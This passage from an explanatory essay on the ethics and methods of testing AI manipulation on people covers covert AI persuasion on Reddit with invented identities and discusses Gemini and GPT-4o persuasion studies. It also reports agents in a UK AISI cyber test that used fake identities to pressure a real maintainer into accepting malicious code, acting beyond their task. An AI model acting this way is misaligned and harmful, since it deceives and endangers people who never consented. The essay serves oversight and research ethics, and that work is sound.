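Letting participants withdraw their data can also bias the result. Suppose the chatbot seriously distresses 100 of 1,000 participants, and half of those 100 withdraw their data while everyone else stays. The recorded rate of serious distress falls from 10% to about 5%. Researchers should therefore report how many people withdrew. They could also describe the whole experiment to a separate group beforehand and ask whether its members would agree to take part. If many said no, that would be a good reason to abandon the design.

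Finally, an ethics board can waive consent altogether. Under the Common Rule's general provision for waivers, the board must find that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably use the information in a form that does not identify people;
- the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
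- participants will receive relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The disclosure experiments are relevant to whether a study could be done without a waiver of consent. A researcher who says a warning would ruin her experiment is making a claim that can be tested, and the conspiracy study gives a review board some reason to ask for a pilot first. The supplement experiment would probably be too risky for a waiver anyway if it recruited anxious people with real symptoms and did not warn them.

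European ethicists use a similar list. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, discusses an experiment in which Zurich researchers used AI to argue with strangers on Reddit. She would check whether the risk is no greater than in daily life, whether another method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge is worth the lack of consent. Researchers must then inform people as soon as possible and let them remove their data.

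### The University of Zurich experiment

In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich presented four planned studies to an ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. One would use AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The forum has 3.8 million members and bans bots. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". In non-binding advice, it told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

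The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments. The forum's users, its volunteer moderators and Reddit itself did not know about them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the system. For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model picked one through a series of comparisons, and the system published it after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, the models also received another model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history.

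The accounts posted under invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

The researchers also deceived the model that profiled users. They told it in the prompt that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, although no user had consented. This was dishonest, and it also limits what the study can show about the model's restraint, because a model that profiles people when told they have consented might not do so without that assurance.

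The researchers measured success in *deltas*, the symbol a poster gives to a commenter who has changed the poster's view. In an unpublished draft, they reported that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters. A delta is a public acknowledgement of a good argument, so it may not show a lasting change of belief. Forum members also questioned whether the researchers could know that everyone they argued with was human.

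#### The dispute

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The two groups argued for more than a month, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. They also complained to the university and asked it to block publication of the results.

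In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers defended the study by saying that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment by hand for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but considered the topic important enough to justify doing so. They also called the study low-risk and said its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, in a comment that Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reproduces.

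The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first. They objected that the team had manipulated members without asking, when it could have just observed them. The university formally warned the principal investigator, but it initially considered the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. They later issued a fuller apology, and the committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

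Part of the researchers' defence is sound. People on r/changemyview invite disagreement, so an unexpected counterargument intrudes less there than it would in a support group. But they invite it from other people, under rules that ban undisclosed AI. Labelling the comments as AI-written would also have ended this study, because the moderators would have removed them and nobody would have believed an AI's account of being raped.

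However, unfeasibility is a weaker excuse for not seeking consent than it looks. Researchers can find out whether AI changes opinions by asking volunteers, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did. Only a covert experiment could show how well an AI with a false life story persuades people on a real forum who think it is human. The study's unique scientific value therefore came mostly from its deception, which was the hardest part to justify. The study also probably exceeded minimal risk. Hurst, who acknowledged that she was judging with hindsight, thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified it from being minimal risk, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life.

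#### What the comments contained

After the scandal, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the identities, kinds of authority and mental shortcuts in the archive's 1,532 comments.

| Feature of the comment | Share of the 1,532 comments |
|---|---|
| Refers to the other person's identity, or claims one for the account | 67.2% |
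| Claims an identity in the first person | 42.9% |
| Appeals to direct personal experience | 64.7% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a study or a law | 74.8% |
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93.3% |

The claims of personal experience are the most serious finding. A language model has no childhood or career, so if the labels are right, the accounts invented personal experience in 991 comments. The researchers' manual check did not prevent this. People who weighed those comments were relying on invented evidence, so they were deceived even by a narrow definition.

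The other figures are less damaging. Disagreement is normal on a forum that exists for it, and citing a real study is rational persuasion. Jaidka and Ahmed found both more often in the AI comments than earlier research had in human comments, but they did not compare human and AI comments in the same discussions.

They also looked for cues that encourage mental shortcuts. One of these, using a vivid example as evidence that something is common, appeared in 43.8% of comments. The paper lists confirmation bias among the most prevalent cues, but it ranks fifth of eight in the paper's own counts, at 24.4%. The reported accuracy of these labels is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers measured it on the same examples they had used to revise their instructions.

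The archive does not show which model or version of the experiment produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether invented identities earned more deltas. Their analysis is therefore good evidence of what the accounts attempted, but it does not estimate how well the invented identities worked.

### Two less intrusive experiments

OpenAI had already tested its models on material from the same forum without posting anything there. Its models wrote replies to posts in a downloaded copy, and recruited testers rated how persuasive the replies were. The moderators contrasted this with the Zurich study because OpenAI did not experiment on people who had not consented. The forum's members had not agreed to the use of their posts in this test, but nobody tried to influence their views.

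In the safer method, a tester who rates an argument about housing costs judges how it might affect someone else, and her own opinion is not at stake. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings do not always match actual changes of opinion. Ratings are a good way to compare how convincing two replies look, but a poor measure of how a false story about abuse affects a person who believes it.

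In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) did intervene on Reddit without consent, but far more gently. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they used automated accounts to give users small awards, worth about a dollar each, for their posts and comments. Some accounts looked human and others were openly bots. In a short message, the accounts praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the award came from a lottery. The study covered 2,442 contributions, including a control group that got no award.

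The London School of Economics gave ethical approval for the study by Oda and colleagues, who acknowledge that they did not obtain consent and that they used "a mild form of deception". The accounts appeared human but were automated, and the researchers assigned the praise at random, regardless of what the person had written. They defend the design as necessary for realism. To limit the risk, they avoided forums about politics and mental health and screened out posts on sensitive topics.

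The awards did not make people more active. Awards from a bot lottery may have slightly reduced activity, although Oda and colleagues did not correct this result for multiple comparisons. They decided that collecting more data would be ethically problematic, since the awards seemed to bring no benefit. In effect, the lack of consent limited the study's size as well as the kind of message it could use.

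This experiment comes much closer than the Zurich one to meeting the conditions for a waiver. Undeserved praise is part of daily life online, and warning people that some compliments were random would have defeated the purpose. The debriefing is harder to defend. Oda and colleagues plan a single public post when the study is published, because they think people are unlikely to remember the award, but most recipients will never see that post. The researchers know the usernames and had already sent messages with the awards, so they could have written to each person and offered to delete their data. They also used software that imitates a human visitor, because Reddit no longer lets outside programs give awards automatically. They acknowledge this in their ethics statement but do not mention asking Reddit or any moderators for permission.

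### Whether a community can consent

Hurst thinks the Zurich researchers needed the moderators' permission. The rule that researchers must ask a community's authorities originally applied to rural communities, she explains, but it also covers schools, where a researcher asks the administration before approaching the pupils. Moderators similarly protect a shared space. Sen and colleagues' guidelines include a similar requirement.

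Moderators' consent is an imperfect substitute for members' consent. Moderators are volunteers, and most of the forum's 3.8 million members did not choose them. It would be odd if a few moderators could consent, on behalf of a rape survivor, to an AI telling her a false story about rape.

Moderators' power to refuse a study is easier to justify than their power to approve one, because refusal leaves members as they were, while approval still denies each member the chance to decide. Community permission should therefore be required in addition to individual consent or a valid waiver. As a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested, it would also help to ask members in general terms whether they would accept hidden experiments. They could then vote on the principle without learning which comments were part of a study.

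A community also has interests that no single member can waive. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A loss of trust would also affect people who never read an AI comment. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research includes the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated among those affected. Many members of these groups do not use the forum, so consent from every forum member would not have covered them.

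A right to refuse can also let people who should be studied avoid scrutiny. A forum that spreads dangerous medical advice would probably turn researchers away, and so might the maker of a companion app. The Coalition complains that companies already cite fears about unethical research to limit work in the public interest. A sensible compromise is to give communities a veto over hidden interventions but not over all observation.

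Observational studies also raise consent problems. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who retracted a paper based on public posts after it distressed the community they had studied. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned anything like an ethics board.

### Who reviews the research

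An American university board can reject a study that falls under the Common Rule, while the Zurich committee could only advise. The project also shows that responsibility for a study can be unclear. The university says the researchers are responsible because the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began. That is hard to reconcile with the formal warning it gave the principal investigator. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not yet know whether the study belonged to the university or to individuals.

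Even a strict board might have missed the worst comments. Hurst admits she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. In an ordinary experiment, a board can read the script that participants will hear, but here it could at most have read the prompts, because the models had not yet written the comments. Plans can also change after approval. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the board approved arguments based on users' values and that the study then went beyond what it had approved. Boards could ask for a large sample of outputs before approval, forbid invented identities, and require a new review whenever the prompts change.

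Companies can set up their own review boards, such as Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee. Such a committee may understand the system under test better than a university board, and it can apply the same standards. But the company decides how much power the committee has and which projects it must review, and may also want to release the product. Outside members and published decisions would make the committee's approval more convincing.

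Many tests never go before a review board. In 2014, academics and politicians criticised Facebook for secretly changing what thousands of users saw from their friends to study their moods. Facebook defended the study's purpose but later admitted it had gone about it the wrong way. The Coalition believes companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under even less oversight than academics face. It gives no count. Secret experiments are hard to count, which is partly why it calls for laws requiring companies to disclose experiments on the public.

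A supplement company could randomly assign its customers to an honest chatbot or one that frightens them, then compare sales. A university team with federal funding would need approval from an institutional review board to run the same experiment. Because the company pays for the test itself, the Common Rule, the US regulation for federally supported research on people, might not require it to consult a board or tell the customers afterwards.

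## Practical obstacles that remain after ethical approval

An ethics board might well approve the study in which a companion app's maker switches off guilt-inducing farewells for a random half of existing users, provided that all the users consent. Researchers could then compare how many people in each half had an emergency hospital admission for a mental health crisis within three months. The study could still fail to show whether the farewells affect admissions, and most of the reasons apply to other tests of manipulation too.

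### Harms too rare to count

Suppose that 2 in 10,000 users have such an admission within three months if the farewells stay on, and 1 in 10,000 if they are off. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people that researchers need in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first term is 7.84, the square bracket is about 0.0003, and the squared difference is 0.00000001. The result is about 235,000 people in each group, or 470,000 in total. The Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation had about 2% as many participants.

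The researchers would expect about 47 admissions in one group and 24 in the other. With so few cases, ordinary faults in the data can greatly affect the result. If hospital records miss half of the admissions in both groups, the study needs twice as many people. If the users in the worst state stop answering the researchers' messages, the difference between the groups could disappear.

The earlier example, a harm that doubles from 1% to 2%, needed about 2,300 people in each group. If the harm were a hundred times rarer, the study would need a hundred times as many people, but the number of extra cases would still be about 23. An experiment that deliberately exposed people to manipulation would therefore injure as many people whether the harm it was designed to detect was rare or common.

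Researchers can make the study smaller by recruiting people at higher risk. If 1% of the recruits would be admitted anyway, 2,300 in each group would again be enough. But researchers must offer care to people so close to a crisis, and good care would prevent some of the admissions the study is meant to count.

Researchers can also count something more common, such as putting off a call to a friend or doctor. If the farewells raised the share of users who did this from 10% to 15%, about 680 people in each group would be enough to detect the change. The result would be useful, but researchers could draw conclusions about hospital admissions from it only if other evidence linked admissions to these delays.

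Drug researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. A commentary published by INHN, a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, warns that a trial can miss a real side effect if its sample gives less than 80% power. A small manipulation study that finds no serious harm may have missed it for the same reason.

### No manipulation in 3,000 trials

Testing whether a model refrains from manipulation requires no human participants, so it is much cheaper. But a short test usually cannot distinguish a model that never manipulates from one that rarely does.

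If a model manipulates at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this *rule of three* in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If no manipulation occurs in 3,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. A statistics page from the University of York uses a stricter cut-off of 2.5%, which raises the limit to about 1 in 810.

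Whether that is good enough depends on how many people use the system. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If one in a million of them encountered manipulation each week, that would be 1,200 cases a week, or about 62,000 a year. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no manipulation.

With only 3,000 clean trials, the limit of 1 in 1,000 would correspond to 1.2 million people a week. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it assumes every user is in the situation the researchers tested. If only 1% of users talked to a version used to sell something, the limit would be 12,000 people a week.

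The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a team writes 30 scenarios and runs each of them 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the team effectively has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the limit rises to about 10%. Even if all 3,000 trials were independent, a grader that misses half of the manipulative replies would double the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

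Serious failures can be so rare that a few thousand test runs would probably miss them. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. If each incident took up one run, a developer who checked a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 94% chance of missing all three. These were break-ins rather than manipulation, and they happened because a misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access, so their rate can't be used to predict rates elsewhere.

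### Slow effects and short-lived models

Some harms, such as dependence on a companion app, take months to develop, and a study of them has to last about as long. Recruiting more people doesn't shorten the study, because 10,000 people who each use the app for a day reveal very little about the third month of use.

Meanwhile, a more capable model may overtake the one being tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

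Kalla's experiment on covert persuasion lasted eight weeks, slightly longer than the median time a model holds the lead. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit ran for about four months, and the one that gave Reddit users random awards ran for nine months. If the companion study took three months for approval, two for recruitment, three for follow-up and two for analysis, about six new models would take the lead during those ten months at the median pace.

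This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even within the margin of error, and notes that a stricter count would moderately lengthen several of the leads. A model that loses the lead can also stay in use for a long time, particularly inside another company's product.

Some findings also go out of date faster than others. An update or a single new line in a model's instructions can change how often it manipulates, while the way a lonely person reacts to guilt probably changes much more slowly. Researchers can therefore measure how often each new model manipulates and keep using the older evidence about people, although a newer model may write more effective appeals than those in the earlier studies.

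Updates can also spoil a study while it is running. If the company replaces the model in the sixth week, each participant will have talked to two different systems, and the average result won't accurately describe either one. The company could agree to keep the old version running for participants. But if the update fixes a safety problem, participants would have a less safe product than other users because they volunteered, so the agreement should allow safety fixes even if they complicate the results.

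### Testing without the safeguards

A test of a chatbot measures what users receive now if its protective filter is on, and how much the model holds back on its own if the filter is off.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, sometimes turns off developers' filters to find out the most a model can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls this common practice in tests of advanced models, but acknowledges that the public cannot buy the models in the form AISI tested.

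A rate of manipulation measured without the filter therefore overstates what users face, and it is hard to correct. Suppose a model drafts manipulative messages in 40% of conversations and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of them. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate that users will receive such a message in 4 of every 10,000 conversations. That estimate is right only if the filter's mistakes are random. A filter trained on crude threats will probably catch those but miss a gently worded appeal to guilt, which might be more effective. Developers should also test the complete product and report the two results separately.

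Removing a filter is harder to justify when real people take part, because it exposes them to more risk than customers face. Researchers also add protections that ordinary customers do not get, such as a screening interview, a warning and a counsellor's number. A study that removes the company's protections and adds the researchers' could test a system that nobody uses.

### People outside the study

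A test without human participants can still put people at risk. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models acting as *agents*, meaning that they carried out a long task by themselves. The challenge used a simulated network and needed no human participants. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

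In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. The agent used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

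AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. It had not told any agent to deceive people, or told them not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed.

Pressure from invented people is clearly manipulation, so this is strong evidence that a current model can attempt it on a real person without being told to. It is poor evidence of how often that happens, because the runs were not independent and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. One agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also could not establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

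Outsiders have had little chance to check this account. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests, but it published a technical report and said it intended to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on an outside review.

The maintainer had not agreed to take part. An ethics board reading the plan beforehand would probably have seen a software test with no human participants, and might have decided it had nothing to review. AISI contacted the GitHub users involved only afterwards, through the platform that hosts the project.

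The same could happen in a study of manipulation. A companion chatbot that can send email could write to a participant's sister, who never signed a consent form. Researchers should therefore list everyone the system could reach and block every channel the study does not need. Similarly, AISI will now require a reason for giving agents internet access, and will plan its tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. These restrictions make tests somewhat less realistic, because researchers who block email cannot find out how the chatbot would have used it.

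### Helping a participant in time

The agent had been misbehaving since 25 July, but AISI did not detect this until an automated alert flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* (2026), the most serious incident lasted 34.5 hours. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

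A study with vulnerable people would need someone to follow each conversation live, or a program that does so and alerts a person. Trained crisis staff would have to be on duty whenever participants can use the chatbot, with the authority to interrupt and with each participant's location and phone number. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is at least five full-time employees once holidays and sickness are included. Participants would have to agree to all this, and they may confide less in a chatbot if they know that a stranger is reading.

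False alarms would take up much of the staff's time. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations becomes dangerous, and that the program catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 conversations it would raise about 109 alarms, and nine or ten would be real. Staff would have to treat every alarm as urgent, and the program would still miss 1 dangerous conversation in 20.

Monitoring may miss manipulation in a private conversation or detect it too late. AISI's staff noticed unusual network traffic, but a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking produces no such signal, and each message may look kind when read alone. The delays that De Freitas and colleagues measured lasted less than two minutes on average, so the harm could occur before anyone read an alert. A person in crisis might also come to harm hours after the conversation, when there is nothing left to monitor.

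Researchers could instead have a staff member approve every message before it is sent. This is safer, but it slows the conversation and means the study tests the chatbot and reviewer together. Reviewers also miss things, as the Zurich researchers did.

A *stopping rule* is a condition, set before a study begins, under which researchers must halt it. It protects everyone who has not yet been harmed, whereas monitoring protects individuals. A good rule is hard to write when the harm is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people would have an emergency admission anyway. A group of 10,000 then has a 63% chance of at least one admission even if the chatbot is harmless. A rule that halts the study at the first admission would probably end a harmless study, but one that waits for five could let a dangerous study continue.

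Delays in detecting harm make this worse. If 500 people join each week and a serious harm takes four weeks to detect, another 2,000 people will have started before the researchers learn of the first case. They could base the stopping rule on earlier signs, such as a sharp rise in distress scores, if there is reason to think these signs come before the harm. Recruiting slowly also helps, but it lengthens a study that may already run longer than the model stays in use.

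When staff help a participant before she is harmed, the researchers also lose the outcome they wanted to observe. They could count interventions instead, but that number partly depends on how cautious the staff are. Staff who read the messages can usually guess which version of the chatbot a participant has, and may step in sooner for the manipulative one. The count would then make that version look worse than it is, although few people would want staff to delay help to avoid this bias.

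### Too expensive, uninformative or unsafe

More funding can remove only some of the obstacles that lead a developer to call a study unfeasible, so it helps to know which kind the developer means.

A study is *unsafe* if it could seriously harm a participant or bystander before anyone could detect and stop the harm. Safety should be settled first, because neither a large budget nor a good design excuses an unsafe study. More money makes a study safer only if it buys protection that works in time. For example, no number of staff could make it safe to send manipulative farewells to people in suicidal crisis.

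A study is *uninformative* if its result would probably look the same whether or not the system is harmful, or if the study would describe a different system from the one in question. Researchers can check for this by writing down beforehand which result would change their decision and how likely that result would be if the system were dangerous. For example, a study of 1,161 people would probably find no cases of a harm that affects 1 or 2 people in 10,000, even if the system causes it. The same study might answer a smaller question well, such as how long people stay in a conversation after a guilt-inducing farewell. If a study cannot answer any useful question, even a small risk to participants is hard to justify.

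A study is *too expensive* if it would be safe and informative but the people who want to run it cannot pay for it. Whether they can pay depends heavily on who they are. Few university teams could recruit 470,000 users of a companion app. A company with several million users could run the study for far less by switching off the farewells for a random half of the users who agree to take part. It would still have to meet the legal conditions on live testing and pay for access to hospital records. If such a company says the study costs too much, it should publish the sample size and costs it assumed so that others can check them.

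## Experiments with invented products and small stakes

A safe study of the supplement chatbot can use real people and real conversations but limit what participants stand to lose. In a *mock-stakes experiment*, researchers invent the product or organisation, or keep the possible loss very small, and they correct any false beliefs before participants leave. Such studies need far fewer people than a study of hospital admissions would. However, it is hard to tell how much can be learned about choices between real supplements from choices between invented ones.

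### The Google DeepMind experiments

In the largest example, Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies. Each study covered one of three subjects (public policy, finance or health) in one of three countries (the UK, the US or India). The participants were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read six information cards that favoured one option. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. Under *explicit steering*, the model also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had only the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it.

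In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 or £1,000 (₹100,000 in India) between two invented funds, one stable and one risky. British and American participants also received a bonus of £1 or $1, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. The researchers told them that a replay of past markets might double or halve the stake, but admitted in the debriefing that no replay had taken place. In the policy task, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 or $3 bonus to an invented campaign group. They had to stay in the browser window so that they could not look the group up. The health task was the supplement experiment described earlier.

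The experiments randomly assigned which option the cards or the model promoted. About half of the finance participants therefore heard arguments for the stable fund, and switching to it may have been sensible. Neither supplement was clearly better, since one worked faster and the other had fewer side effects. The experiments measure whether a model can change a decision, but not whether the new decision is worse. In finance and health, asking to speak to a professional adviser also counted as successful persuasion, although an adviser might well stop a real customer from making a mistake.

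The table shows how many of the participants who had leaned against the promoted option switched to it, and how many of all participants put up bonus money. The percentages are calculated from the counts and odds ratios in the paper's appendix.

| Outcome | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
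| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, both versions of the model clearly did better than the cards on both beliefs and money. In policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version with manipulative tactics changed more minds than the cards did, and neither version had a detectable effect on spending.

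### Why the model did worst in health

King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health. The reason for this finding matters because a company that sells a health chatbot might find it reassuring.

One possible reason, Akbulut and colleagues suggest, is that the model's built-in safeguards made it stick closely to the information in its instructions when the subject was health, which would make the conversation dull. When the model had only the hidden goal, participants rated its knowledge of health 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for policy. They also found it more repetitive when it discussed health.

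The health cards may also have been an unusually persuasive control, which would make the model look weaker by comparison. They imitated reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards imitated analysts' opinions and the policy cards imitated summaries of search results.

A stronger control and safeguards are both plausible explanations, but for different versions of the model. With manipulative tactics, more people switched in health (55%) than in policy (49%). The model looks less effective in health only because 46% of people switched with the cards there, compared with 31% in policy. With only the hidden goal, fewer people switched in health than in either other subject. Safeguards could explain that, but a stronger control could not. This comparison is only suggestive, because the three tasks also differed in other ways.

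The choice of control also affects the finance result. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted fund, the odds of becoming much more committed to it were 4.8 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards. This ratio depends on the cards as well as the model, and the finance cards strengthened the preferences of only 17% of such people, compared with 58% for the health cards. The manipulative model also strengthened fewer preferences in finance (49%) than in health (59%). Another group that saw no persuasive material would have shown how much the cards and the model each contributed.

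If safeguards explain the health result, it applies only while they work, and a company that builds its own product on the model could weaken them by giving the model different instructions. If the cards explain the result, it is hardly evidence of safety.

### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In health and policy, for example, Indian participants were more likely to act on their views, but fewer had become more committed to them.

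This is a good reason not to apply a British result to India, but it does not show that AI manipulates Indians more easily. The comparisons appear to pool everyone in a country, including those who only read cards. People in one country may be more willing to sign petitions or spend a bonus, regardless of who asks. The policies, funds and bonuses also varied. The paper gives two figures for the Indian investment bonus, ₹180 in the main text and ₹60 in an appendix. A fairer test would compare how much the model adds to the effect of the cards in each country.

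### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues also had another language model search the policy conversations for their eight manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. They did not count cues in the finance or health conversations because they had checked that model's accuracy only on policy, so the study does not measure how often the tested model used fear in conversations about health.

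The 8.8% figure is evidence about the model's restraint in using manipulation, since it had a goal that manipulation would serve but was not told to manipulate. But its instructions also ruled out deception, which may partly explain the low figure. More than 8.8% of people encountered a cue. If cues occurred at random, about 37% of conversations with five responses would contain at least one, though fewer would if cues clustered in the same conversations.

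These counts are approximate. The grader was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Its agreement with experts on some of the difficult cases was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably more reliable than either figure, because the same grader produced both.

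In policy, more than three times as many cues brought little visible gain. The model instructed to use manipulative tactics switched 49% of people and the model without that instruction switched 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. With about 500 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from 2 points in favour of the plainer version to 10 points in favour of the manipulative one. In health, and on one measure in finance, the instruction did make the model significantly more effective. The paper therefore concludes only that the number of cues does not *consistently* predict the effect.

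Results varied by cue. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on outside sources. These results don't show that fear is ineffective, because the model may have turned to fear when a participant was already resisting, and the researchers did not correct the results for the number of comparisons.

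*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a similar gap between tactics and effects. It applied several published methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to 1,035 conversations between people and a chatbot. Most of the scores had no detectable relationship with how far people's beliefs moved, except for a general 1-to-5 rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

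Invented products are harder to use for testing a chatbot that promotes false beliefs, because those beliefs are about the real world. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced such beliefs and then tried to remove them. Three of the researchers also wrote *Just the Facts*, the study of warnings described earlier.

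In four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. In three of the studies, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for it, and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The second study used the ordinary version, and the results were similar, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this, since the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

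Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made more difference. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall remained at 11.0. In some conversations, the model stopped promoting the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. In others, it still raised belief by selecting true statements that misleadingly supported the theory. Testing on people can detect this kind of influence, which a count of manipulative cues would miss.

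Participants who spread a conspiracy theory can harm other people. The researchers considered it unethical to have anyone publish a post promoting one, so in the fourth study they instead asked participants to write an imaginary social media post and rate how likely they would be to share it.

These mock posts changed less than beliefs did when the chatbot promoted the theory. The share of people who would post in its favour rose by about 9 percentage points after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, and both increases fell just short of statistical significance. When the chatbots argued against the theory, that share fell by 24 points on average. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing something that might be false. They also cite evidence that stated intentions to share are a reasonable guide to real behaviour. But no real audience would see the mock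 posts, so the study doesn't show what the same people would post under their own names.

### Which models refused to mislead

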